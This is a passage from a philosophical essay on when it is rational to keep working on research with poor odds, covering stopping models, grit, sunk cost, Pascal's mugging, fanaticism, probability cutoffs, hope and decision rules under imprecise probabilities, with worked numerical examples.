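*c* < *v* × [(1 − *h*) × *a*/(*r* + *a*) + *h* × *b*/(*r* + *b*)],

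where *v* is the chance that an approach is valid, *h* is the chance that the problem is hard, and *a* and *b* are the success rates for easy and hard problems. With the figures above and a discount rate of 5%, an approach must cost less than about 40% of the value of a solution.

Given this assumption, Wu finds that if hard problems are still soluble, the researcher keeps coming up with new approaches until she succeeds, even if she would have refused to start on a problem she knew to be hard. If she stayed with her first approach indefinitely, the chance that the problem is hard would rise to about 62% by the third year, then fall back to 51% by the thirtieth. By then she would be almost sure that the approach was flawed, and she can learn nothing about the problem from failing with a flawed approach. Since she was willing to develop an approach when the chance was 50%, she eventually becomes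 willing to develop another.

This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the model doesn't count time spent working against the researcher's payoff. New ideas reduce her payoff, but the thirty years of work do not, and she has no other use for that time. The result also changes if a "hard" problem is one that has no solution. Each approach she exhausts is then lasting evidence that the problem can't be solved, and with the figures above it doubles the odds that no solution exists. Wu shows that in this case there is a maximum number of approaches she will try. After that she keeps working on the old ones, but only because doing so doesn't reduce her payoff.

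To bring opportunity cost back into the example, suppose that each year of work takes one researcher-year, new approaches require no extra work, and she tries a new approach every year. Ignoring discounting, she has an 18% chance of success in the first year. If she keeps failing, the chance falls to 16%, 14%, 12%, 10% and 9% in the following years. If a solution is worth ten researcher-years, another year is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 10%, so she should stop after the fifth failure. The table gives the stopping point for other values.

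| Value of a solution (researcher-years) | Stop after, if hard problems take ten times as long | Stop after, if hard problems are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 failed years | 3 failed years |
| 20 | 15 failed years | 5 failed years |
| 100 | Never | 10 failed years |
| 1,000 | Never | 16 failed years |

"Never" appears because a new approach has nearly a 5% chance of success each year even if the problem is certainly hard. That chance is enough to justify continuing whenever a solution is worth more than about 21 researcher-years. If hard problems are impossible, every search should eventually stop, and multiplying the value of a solution by ten extends the search by only about six years. Even a solution worth a million researcher-years would justify only 34 years of failure.

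These searches are short because the approaches have a 50% chance of being valid, which makes each failure very informative. If the chance were 1% and a solution were worth 1,000 researcher-years, the researcher should be prepared to fail for about 260 years instead of 16. If a solution were worth only 100, she should not start. Long persistence is most reasonable where nobody expected any particular attempt to work. But in those cases it is also hard to tell a reasonable search from a hopeless one, since a decade of failure is roughly what one would expect from either.

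The log-uniform prior led to a similar mixture of persistence and declining returns, but it did not distinguish between a failed approach and a failed problem. The calculation does not need hope as an extra reason to continue in either case. A researcher who loses the will to continue may still have hope. Wu also considers an entrepreneur who bears the cost of new ideas herself but shares the reward with an investor. The entrepreneur tries fewer new approaches than would be best for them jointly, and the investor may benefit from offering her a larger share as she grows more pessimistic.

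### Grit as a high bar for bad news

Wu's researcher revises her probabilities perfectly after every setback, but real people can conclude from one harsh review that they have wasted their lives. Morton and Paul start from the worry that an ordinary rational agent must abandon a goal as soon as an alternative has a higher expected value. Difficult careers and relationships usually go through periods when their prospects look poor, so someone who switched whenever this happened would rarely see one through.

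The worry does not apply to every long project, since in the example four failures in a row lower the chance of success but leave the work worth doing. It applies best to close calls, such as the choice facing a PhD student who would also be happy as a lawyer and expects law school to be easier. A slightly discouraging term could give law school the higher expected value, and a slightly encouraging one could reverse that.

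Morton and Paul's solution is to let commitment change how much evidence a person needs before she revises her expectation of success. A student still choosing a subject may rule out English after one disastrous paper, but once she has settled on physics, one bad exam should not convince her that she can't do it. She still responds to the exam by changing how she studies, and she keeps a tally of such results. If they mount up, she lowers her confidence sharply.

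Evidence about a distant goal is often inconclusive, so equally reasonable people may differ over how much of it they need before changing their minds. Morton and Paul argue that concern for accuracy rules out the worst policies for deciding how much to require, but that a person may rationally have whichever of the remaining policies best serves her aims. For many people, that policy is one that guards against premature despair. But an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, and never managed it, cannot become entitled to expect a career as a world-class runner by resolving to have one, because her new standard applies only to new evidence and the old evidence is already conclusive.

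They also consider giving hope this role, but decide against it. In their phrase, someone who believes her chances are poor but plans as though they were good is keeping "two sets of books". They think hope makes more sense in a serious illness or an unjust imprisonment, where there is no good alternative to give up. Rioux, by contrast, thinks hope can justify persisting without any change in belief, and Philip Pettit gives hope much the same steadying role that they give the high threshold.

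The stopping example suggests that resilience of this kind need not depart from expected-value reasoning. When a solution is worth ten researcher-years, quitting after the first failed year forgoes an expected net benefit of about 1.1 researcher-years, while staying a year too long, after the fifth failure, loses only about 0.1. A researcher who knows that her confidence falls too far after bad news will do better with a rule that makes her slow to quit than by acting on each day's estimate. The rule must still let her quit eventually, since the loss from each extra year grows towards half a researcher-year.

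This defence supports only being slow to quit. The researcher could do that while keeping her estimate up to date, by deciding to stop only after two bad annual reviews in a row. Morton and Paul want the belief itself to be resilient, because even temporarily believing that one's prospects are too dim can make further effort seem futile. If the evidence supports just one probability, a belief that lags behind it is mistaken, and only preventing worse mistakes can excuse it. If the evidence permits a range, she can use the more favourable end to maximise expected value. But Morton and Paul accept that an uninvested observer has no such reason to be slow to update. A funder choosing between her project and another therefore can't use her resilient estimate to justify the grant.

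Marušić (2022) argues in *No Grit without Freedom* that the account has an awkward consequence. The higher threshold does not apply to evidence that a person has already weighed, so someone who looked into her prospects carefully before committing has less room for grit than someone who rushed in. Marušić would base grit on freedom instead. A graduate student trying to publish in a leading journal may face odds like those of a gambler playing a slot machine for the jackpot, but only the student seems reasonable to persist, because only her result depends on what she does. She can also respond creatively to each rejection, while the gambler can only play again.

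This seems right about the student, and trying new approaches in Wu's model is a creative response of this kind. It helps less with a problem that may be insoluble, because the researcher has no control over whether a solution exists.

The best threshold also depends on how much harm failure would do. Morton and Paul suggest that people with very few resources may do better to stay alert to signs of failure even after committing themselves. A student from a poor family who refuses to drop a course, and then fails it, may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student would just have a bad term. They add that teaching grit in schools may harm disadvantaged children, though they think the question needs more research. This fits the view that resilience is a policy for pursuing expected value, because such a policy should be more cautious when staying too long is ruinous.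 By the same reasoning, a researcher on a one-year contract should be more cautious than a tenured professor.

Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, thinks that scarcity can call for more resilience. The cases there are people with addictions, who keep acting against their better judgement and whose past relapses are strong evidence that they will fail again. Radoilska argues that telling them to pay closer attention to that evidence would make them more irrational. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the people in question would be giving up different things. The student who drops a course can take another, but giving up on recovery may be the worst outcome available to someone with an addiction.

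### Sunk cost

People also persist for a reason that neither Wu's model nor grit supports. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define the sunk cost effect as a greater tendency to continue something after putting money, effort or time into it. They asked students to imagine running an airline with a $10 million research budget for a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that is also invisible to radar, and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money. Only 10 of 60 other students agreed to spend $1 million on the same inferior plane when nothing had yet been invested.

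A $1 million plane might sound shoddier than a $10 million one, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a budget of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. The first comparison matches the money still to be spent but not the finished product, and the second does the reverse. A cleaner result came from a theatre, where they randomly gave some buyers of $15 season tickets a discount. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets and those who had paid less used 3.3, although everyone's tickets were good for the same plays. By the second half, the difference was no longer significant.

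The sunk cost effect can easily be mistaken for resilience, because it affects what people believe. In another version of the airline experiment, students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who had not. But optimism alone does not explain why people keep spending. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants the exact probability of success, and the effect persisted. Someone who was only slow to accept bad news should have no reason to continue a bad project once she accepts that figure.

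In Wu's model, effort that has not produced a solution is evidence against an approach, so the researcher always prefers whichever of her existing approaches has had the least effort, not the most, as someone influenced by sunk costs would. When she returns to an old approach instead of buying a new one, she does so because she would still have to pay for the new one. Likewise, a project that is 90% complete may be worth finishing because only 10% of the cost remains, provided the finished product is worth that much.

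It can be reasonable to take past spending into account. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that spending can carry information, affect a reputation, or leave too little time or money to start again. In *Mnemonomics*, an investor who has forgotten the original forecast for a two-stage project can treat the size of the first investment as a clue to how good the project once looked. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) adds that past efforts are not sunk if later action can change what they contributed to a person's life. A late success might do that for a researcher's twenty years without success, but this benefit to her would matter little to a funder.

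A good check on whether a researcher should carry on is to have her write down early which results would make her stop. If those results arrive and she continues anyway, she should be able to point to something she has learned about the problem or about what finishing would take. If she can point only to the extra years she has put in, she is honouring a sunk cost. This check is better than asking whether she would take over the same project from a stranger, which is too strict because, on Morton and Paul's account, her commitment may entitle her to a higher threshold for giving up than a newcomer's.

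## Does the argument still hold when the probability of success is tiny?

In the stopping example where hard problems were impossible, making a solution ten times as valuable extended the researcher's search by only about six years. But if there is no limit to how valuable a solution could be, then after any run of failures, a large enough value would justify searching for another year.

If we ignore harm, a project has positive net expected value whenever *V* is larger than *C*/Δ*p*. So a project that takes 100 researcher-years and raises the probability of a solution by one in a trillion meets this condition if a solution is worth more than 100 trillion researcher-years. Limitless free energy might be worth that much over the whole future, and physicists who admit that they are fallible can't give perpetual motion a probability of exactly zero. The redundancy argument proves too much if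 it would justify trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

Premise 1 rules out most long shots, because it also requires research to beat its best alternative. But if benefits can be arbitrarily large, the best alternative will probably be another long shot, and a project with a good chance of a modest benefit will have a lower expected value.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a thief who has forgotten his gun. He asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a reward tomorrow. When Pascal doubts that he has the money, the thief claims to have magical powers and offers happy days of life instead. Pascal values happy days without limit, so that twice as many are always twice as good. He puts the chance that the thief has these powers and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the thief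 promises 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is

(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

One reply is that Pascal should have become more sceptical as the promised reward grew. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Pascal reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when he thinks the thief much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. The thief gets round this by asking, before he names the prize, how likely he is to keep *any* promise, and Pascal should not have answered that question with a single number.

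This reply works only if Pascal's doubts grow at least as fast as the promises. If a promise a hundred times larger seems only ten times less likely, the thief can overcome Pascal's doubts by promising more. The reply is also less useful when the size of the prize doesn't depend on anyone's word. A funder can doubt a researcher's method without doubting how many people have the disease. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) rewrites the mugging so that it doesn't rely on the mugger's promise. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument for buying it uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

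### Why it is hard to reject fanaticism

Pascal's reasoning commits him to fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends this view with a case about research. A donor could spend $2,000 on malaria nets and certainly save one life. The same money could instead fund speculative work on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100 and the nets would save a billion lives.

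Wilkinson shares the intuition that this can't be right, but doesn't trust it. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1% as with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results make intuitions about small probabilities less credible, but they do not show that the intuition about one chance in 10^100 is mistaken, since ignoring a 1% risk is a much cruder error.

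The better argument is that rejecting fanaticism leads to other strange conclusions. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving people, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If she thinks it can be better than saving one person for certain, she is judging two choices with the same structure differently, since multiplying every number of lives in the second choice by 1,000 produces the first. If she thinks it can't, and says the same about every sure benefit however small, then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

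In Wilkinson's strangest case, the value of an outcome includes everything good and bad that has ever happened, and the donor is very unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty is wide enough, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some. That seems a compelling reason to choose the risky option. But she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley until she was certain, she would stop preferring that option, whatever she discovered. If the choice is between one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of a vast number, uncertainty on a scale of a million lives is wide enough. Extreme values must also remain fairly likely, and Wilkinson accepts that people may know enough about the past to rule this out.

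Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a similar conflict through a series of trades. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by a thousandth. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting any extra life is below one in 10^21.

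Suppose someone holds a ticket for a prize and is repeatedly offered a trade for a ticket with a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger prize. Beckstead and Thomas prove that she has only three ways to respond. She can be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical, and take every trade. She can be timid and at some point refuse a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or she can deny that "better than" is transitive, and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

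Timidity has more problems than it first appears to. A timid person might think that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however vast. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a rescue of 1,000 people. Someone redesigns the rescue so that, if triggered, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. This is surely an improvement. The next version saves 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 such improvements, the rescue saves nobody when it goes wrong, so the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people. The timid person has to say that this final version is no better than the original.

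Explaining timidity by saying that value has an upper limit raises another problem. How close the world is to that limit may depend on what has happened in distant galaxies. If enough good things had happened there, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would hardly matter. Risk weighting, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, still leads to recklessness in its standard form unless value has a limit.

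None of this establishes that fanaticism is true. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that anti-fanatical intuitions, taken in full generality, conflict with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome can be made better or worse. But Tarsney finds that arguing for even a weak version of fanaticism requires much more contentious premises. Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person violates some very plausible principles about when one option is better than another, and prefers any chance of an infinite good to any guaranteed finite one. A cancer researcher with this preference would have to leave for whichever project had the best chance of an infinite payoff, however small that chance was.

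### Ignoring very small probabilities

The most direct way to justify refusing Pascal's mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends it as a rule for prizes of any size. One of his arguments is that maximising expected value does well over a long enough series of bets, but we live only once, and nobody lives long enough for bets like the mugger's to average out.

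Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life. Moral choices are different, because how well the world goes depends on bets that many people make, and some of those bets will eventually succeed. But if each bet had a one in 10 quadrillion chance, everyone alive would have to take more than a million independent bets before the world could expect a single success. Wilkinson thinks the universe may contain infinitely many other decision-makers, which would help, but a funder might reasonably prefer not to rely on them.

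The main problem with ignoring small probabilities is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible cutoff. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff, and someone who ignored each of them would think the 50% chance worthless. The same is true of research, since there may be thousands of ways to discover a cure.

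Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair that ignores only the unusually good and unusually bad ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but they think it still leads to an extreme form of timidity. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay in defence of cutoffs, instead recommends grouping similar outcomes before ignoring anything, adding up repeated small risks, and letting the weight of a probability fall smoothly to zero. These changes deal with most ordinary cases. The essay concedes that, with a cutoff of one in a million, they fail on a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two prizes are similar enough to group, so the rule ignores all of them.

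Ignoring small probabilities also requires choosing a cutoff. Someone who ignored probabilities below one in a million would refuse the devil's 13,809th trade. By then she would almost certainly die that night, having swapped a certain year of life for a one-in-a-million chance of an unimaginable number of years. A cutoff of 1% would stop her after about 4,600 trades, when she would already have little chance of surviving. People who used that cutoff would also not insure against fairly common disasters. So a cutoff low enough to be safe in everyday life is too low to prevent many choices that seem fanatical. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues for a moderate theory that avoids fanaticism, but any such theory still has to deal with the trades.

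### A small share of a large chance

Few researchers face odds like Pascal's, but many have only a small chance of making the difference themselves. Suppose a field has a 10% chance of solving its problem if 5,000 people each work on it for ten years, and no chance otherwise. On average, each person adds one chance in 50,000. The field's 50,000 researcher-years are worth spending if a solution is worth more than 500,000 researcher-years, because 10% of 500,000 is 50,000. An average person's ten years are worth spending on the same condition, because 500,000 divided by 50,000 is 10. Dividing the work among more people makes each person's chance smaller, but it doesn't make the case for the work depend on a bigger prize. (The newest recruit may add less than the average, since returns usually diminish.)

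If the whole field had one chance in a trillion of succeeding, by contrast, a solution would have to be worth more than 50 quadrillion researcher-years. The argument for joining resembles the thief's argument only in this case, because reasoning is fanatical when the entire effort has a tiny chance of success, not when just one person in it does.

This distinction matters a lot to people who ignore probabilities below a cutoff. If all 5,000 researchers used a cutoff of one in 10,000, they would all quit and the field's 10% chance would disappear. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers this problem for people trying to prevent human extinction, each of whom is very unlikely to make the difference. According to *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen replies that ignoring such chances runs into collective action problems.

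Voting has a similar structure, and EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* uses it to argue that work on unlikely but very important outcomes need not be a mugging. Suppose a vote has one chance in 10 million of deciding an election, and the better result would be worth $100 to each of 50 million people. The vote then has an expected value of $500, and hardly anyone would call it fanatical to spend half an hour voting. The comparison is limited, though, because an election is sure to produce a result, and past elections show how often the result is close. Five thousand researchers may all fail because their problem has no solution, and there may be no similar problems to show how likely that is.

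Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill prefer the example of seat belts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt for the journey. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, while a fanatic would sacrifice any amount. It compares wearing one with spending $100 million on a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 trillion future lives, when the same money would certainly save 100,000 people now. The two choices are alike only if fastening a seat belt is about a billionth as bad as dying, and the essay holds that it is less bad than that.

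The essay also argues that people should judge repeated risks together. Otherwise, someone who ignores risks below a cutoff might dismiss the risk of each mile and drive 500 miles without a seat belt. Over a lifetime, the risk of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, which is too high for any sensible cutoff to exclude. A comment on the essay identifies a limit to this argument. A driver who talks herself out of wearing a seat belt today may do the same tomorrow, so she has some control over her lifetime risk. A researcher has much less control over whether thousands of other researchers stay in their jobs.

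The expected-value calculation gives the same answer for one researcher as for 5,000, so it works without this appeal to the group. Defenders of cutoffs rely on the appeal, so they have to explain which efforts belong together. The essay counts a $10 donation as part of humanity's whole effort to prevent extinction, but would ignore an imaginary independent researcher whose work reduced the risk by one in 10^20. That researcher could claim to be part of the same effort. A reasonable rule is to count people together only if their work contributes to the same route to a solution, so a homeopath couldn't justify their work by the chance that cancer research as a whole will succeed.

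### Does hope set a lower limit?

If expected value justifies too much, hope on the standard account justifies even more, since it has no minimum probability. Pascal wants the happy days and thinks them possible, so he hopes for them. Of the accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only Wheatley's (1958) rules out hoping for something extremely improbable. Under expected-value reasoning, the prize must at least grow as the odds get worse. If the thief had promised only 5 quadrillion days, the offer would have been worth half a happy day, and the wallet is worth a whole one. Pascal should then have kept his wallet, though he could still have hoped for the days.

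A hope can be irrational, however, and philosophers disagree about whether rational hope requires a minimum probability. Darrel Moellendorf (2020) and Katie Stockdale (2021) hold that the outcome must be probable to some degree. Adrienne Martin puts more weight on what hope does for the person, and counts a hope as rational as long as hopeful thoughts, feelings and actions serve that person's rational ends. On this view Bess, the patient in the drug trial, can hope rationally at odds far below 1% if hoping helps her to live well. Miriam Schleiffer McCormick thinks that evidence and usefulness both count and affect each other. Andy Mueller holds that nobody can rationally hope for something while knowing that it won't happen. That may rule out hoping for perpetual motion, but it is less clear that it rules out Pascal's hope. If Pascal gives the thief's promise a positive probability of being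 kept, he may not count as knowing that the thief will break it.

If hope required a minimum probability, it could give the sensible answer about the wallet where simple expected value does not. But that answer would come from the minimum, which anyone can add to expected value without mentioning hope, as Monton does. Choosing the minimum would also be as hard as choosing Monton's cutoff. Letting it fall as the stakes rise would avoid an arbitrary line, but then a large enough prize could again justify acting on any odds. Substantial hope could make matters worse, because if it gives the best outcome extra weight, as Rioux thinks, a hopeful Pascal would have even more reason to hand over his wallet.

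Hope has one advantage over individual cutoffs. Researchers usually hope that someone will solve the problem, not just that they will solve it themselves, so the relevant probability is the field's 10%, not their own one in 50,000. Someone who thinks hope is rational only above a minimum probability can therefore accept that all 5,000 researchers may rationally hope. But none of them can use this hope to decide whether to stay, because it would be just as rational for someone who adds nothing to the field's chance or who has left for a more useful job.

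People who work at very poor odds face this choice. In a 2022 post known as "Death with Dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky took a very bleak view of the prospects for AI alignment. One commenter wrote that they might have given up alignment research if they had believed the odds were that low. They thought the real odds were better, but would not have sacrificed much of their present life for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future. Someone else replied that even a 1% chance would be far too high to justify giving up, but accepted that some odds would be too low to justify continuing. On the standard account of hope, both could have hoped at any of these odds, so hope could not have settled which of them was right.

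## What if no probability of success can be defended?

An expected-value calculation needs a probability of success, even if it is only one in a trillion, and many researchers cannot supply one. A researcher asked whether her work raises the chance of a solution by one in a hundred or by one in a hundred thousand might reasonably say that the evidence favours neither figure, nor any figure in between.

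The prior chance that the problem is insoluble can decide whether the research looks worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, the expected benefit covered the cost at some values of this chance and not at others. A funder who can't defend any one value can't say whether the benefit exceeds the cost, and so can't justify premise 2 of the redundancy argument, that the research is better than its best alternative.

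### From an urn to an unsolved problem

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the best-known example of choice without known probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose whether to win $100 for drawing a red ball or for drawing a black one. They then choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Very often they pick red the first time and "black or yellow" the second. No probabilities can explain both choices. If red is more likely than black, then "red or yellow" must be more likely than "black or yellow", because a yellow ball wins either bet.

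These people seem to want to know the odds. A bet on red wins 30 times in 90, but a bet on black might win anywhere from 0 to 60 times in 90. Ellsberg calls information ambiguous when it is too scanty, unreliable or conflicting to give much confidence in any estimate. The choices violate the axioms of the statistician L. J. Savage, but many people, including Savage himself, kept their choices after thinking about the conflict.

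The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) attributes to Al-Najjar and Weinstein a less interesting explanation, that people may be choosing as though whoever offers the bet could have rigged the odds. This is less plausible for research, because nobody makes a problem hard in order to win a bet, although grant applicants do have a motive to make it sound easy.

Ellsberg expected the results of research and development to seem ambiguous too. But a problem that nobody knows to be soluble is more ambiguous than the urn. Someone betting on the urn knows how many balls it holds and what colours they can be. A researcher may have no comparable problems to count, and the approach that works, if there is one, may not have occurred to anyone. This is deep uncertainty, in which the evidence does not support any single probability for the outcomes that matter. Kollin,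 Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, note that people usually apply the term where evidence is very thin or hard to weigh, nobody knows the relevant frequencies, and some of the factors that matter are unknown.

The researcher may still be confident that her work adds less than one chance in a hundred. Many philosophers would therefore describe her beliefs with imprecise probabilities, which are a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which every member has a precise opinion. For the urn, one member gives black a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.6. Each member updates on new evidence in the ordinary way and can calculate an expected value for every option. The choice is easy if they all rank the same option highest, but otherwise she needs a further rule.

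### One project under several rules

Suppose a project costs 10 researcher-years and a solution would be worth 10,000. The added probability of success lies somewhere between 0.00001 and 0.01, and the evidence does not narrow it further. (These figures are invented.) The expected net benefit is then

0.00001 × 10,000 − 10 = −9.9 at the lowest probability, and

0.01 × 10,000 − 10 = +90 at the highest.

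The project breaks even at a success probability of 0.001, well inside the range. For simplicity, the alternative here is to leave the resources unspent, with a net benefit of 0.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maximin expected utility in 1989. Someone who follows this rule picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Here the lowest expected value is −9.9 for the project and 0 for declining it, so they would decline. The rule accounts for the usual choices at the urn, but Mogensen objects in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that it requires people to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. It may be rational to be that pessimistic, but surely it isn't irrational to be less so.

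Maximin is especially awkward for research. Suppose a study taking one researcher-year would reveal the true added probability. A funder using maximin would refuse even the study, because in the worst case the probability is 0.00001 and the year is wasted.

Leonid Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of the worst case and the best. The weight on the best case, *α*, is the index of optimism. Ellsberg describes the criterion as applying to pay-offs, but it works in the same way for expected values. The funder should start the project if

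*α* × 90 + (1 − *α*) × (−9.9) > 0,

which is true once *α* exceeds about 0.1. Anyone with an index below one half would make the usual choices at the urn. So a person can dislike ambiguity quite strongly and still take on this project. (Whether the index measures a kind of hope is a further question.)

Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the estimate when the person is more confident in it. Suppose the funder's best guess at the added probability is 0.002, for a net benefit of +10. The project scores about −4.9 if that guess gets a weight of one quarter, and about +5.0 if it gets three quarters. More evidence can therefore justify starting the project even if it doesn't change the best guess. Ellsberg acknowledges that the rule favours familiar actions over innovations, and that some people might prefer to reverse it.

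Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is more permissive. An option passes if it is best under at least one probability in the set. (Levi adds further conditions that depend on the person's values.) Funding the project is best at 0.01 and declining is best at 0.00001, so the funder may do either.

Truman Bewley's rule is to keep the status quo unless a change would be better at every probability under consideration, so the funder should not start the project. But suppose the project is already under way, and another 10 researcher-years would add the same probability of success. Stopping is now the change, and because the project looks worthwhile at a probability of 0.01, the funder should continue. Two funders with the same beliefs and the same future costs would therefore make opposite choices because one had already begun. This looks uncomfortably like the sunk cost effect, although the amount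 already spent makes no difference under Bewley's rule.

Maximality, the rule that Mogensen finds too plausible to dismiss, keeps Bewley's demand for unanimity but drops the special treatment of the status quo. An option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability. This gives the same answer as E-admissibility when there are two options, but it can be more lenient when there are three. Suppose the funder could also run a half-sized project, which costs 6 researcher-years because of overheads and adds half as much probability. Below 0.001 it is better to do nothing, and above 0.001 it is better to run the full project, so the half-sized one is never best. Maximality still permits it, because no single alternative is better throughout the range, even though every member of the committee would reject it. E-admissibility forbids it, but Mogensen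 points out that E-admissibility also rules out the usual choices at the urn.

| Rule | Start the project? | Stop it, if it is under way and needs another 10 researcher-years? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | No | Yes |
| Hurwicz, with an index above about 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz, with an index below about 0.1 | No | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Either is permissible | Either is permissible |
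| Maximality | Either is permissible | Either is permissible |
| Bewley's rule | No | No |

A funder whose rule permits both options can't conclude that they are equally good. If they were, a small advantage would decide between them. Here, cutting the cost from 10 researcher-years to 9 only moves the range to between −8.9 and +91, so the rule still permits both.

### When larger stakes settle the choice

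A defender of the redundancy argument may think these rules are a distraction. If the stakes are high enough, the project will look worthwhile even at the lowest probability. In the example this is correct. At 0.00001 the expected benefit exceeds the cost of 10 once a solution is worth more than

10 / 0.00001 = 1,000,000 researcher-years.

Above that value, the project has a higher expected value than declining it at every probability in the range. Someone using maximin or Hurwicz's criterion, with any index, would therefore accept it. Levi's rule no longer permits declining, and Bewley's no longer defaults to the status quo. In general, if the lowest added probability is *p* and the work can do no harm, a value above *C*/*p* is enough to justify the project under all four rules.

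This result depends on the lowest probability and on the absence of harm, as the table shows.

| Range of the added probability | Net benefit if a solution is worth 10,000 | Net benefit if a solution is worth 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.01 | −9.9 to +90 | +10 to +19,990 |
| 0 to 0.01 | −10 to +90 | −10 to +19,990 |
| −0.001 to 0.01 | −20 to +90 | −2,010 to +19,990 |

If the lowest probability of success is zero, the worst case is losing the project's whole cost, however much a solution would be worth. Someone who uses maximin or Bewley's rule will therefore always reject the project, but someone who uses Hurwicz's criterion with an index above zero will accept it if a solution is worth enough. With an index of 0.01, for example, a solution must be worth more than 100,000.

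The argument from stakes needs a definite minimum probability of success, not just a range in which every probability is above zero. If a funder is sure that the work has some chance of helping but cannot name any figure above zero that the chance must exceed, then however high the stakes are, the range contains a probability too small for those stakes to justify the work. People who say that a problem "might just be soluble, and the stakes are enormous" often show only that the probability is not zero. Partial results or a record of solving similar problems could support a minimum, but the lack of a proof that the problem is insoluble could not.

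People shouldn't include zero in their range of probabilities merely to be cautious. Someone who allows every probability from 0 to 1 that a problem is soluble can never learn anything about its solubility. Whatever the evidence, 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the updated probabilities between them still fill the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. A narrower range, such as 1% to 90%, can move. A result ten times likelier on a soluble problem than on an insoluble one shifts that range to between about 9% and 99%. Some philosophers conclude that the full range from 0 to 1 is never a reasonable state of belief.

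The last row of the table covers work that might make a solution less likely, perhaps by drawing good people away from a better approach or by producing a false solution that everyone trusts. Increasing the value of a solution then makes the best case better and the worst case worse. Someone who uses maximin or Bewley's rule won't start such a project, however high the stakes, while E-admissibility and maximality permit either choice. Hurwicz's criterion can still favour the project at very high stakes, though in this example only if the index is above one eleventh. Ellsberg's rule can too, if the funder's best guess is favourable and she has enough confidence in it. Large stakes can outweigh a fixed harm, such as damage to a laboratory, provided the lowest added probability is positive, but they can't outweigh a possible reduction in the chance of a solution.

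So far the only alternative considered has been to leave the resources unspent. If the same 10 researcher-years would certainly produce 40 elsewhere, a solution has to be worth more than 4 million before the project is the better choice at every probability. If the alternative is another problem with equally high stakes and an equally uncertain chance of success, raising the stakes of both does not help to choose between them. High stakes can therefore show that working on an important problem is better than working on none, but not which important problem to choose.

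### Could there be a single probability after all?

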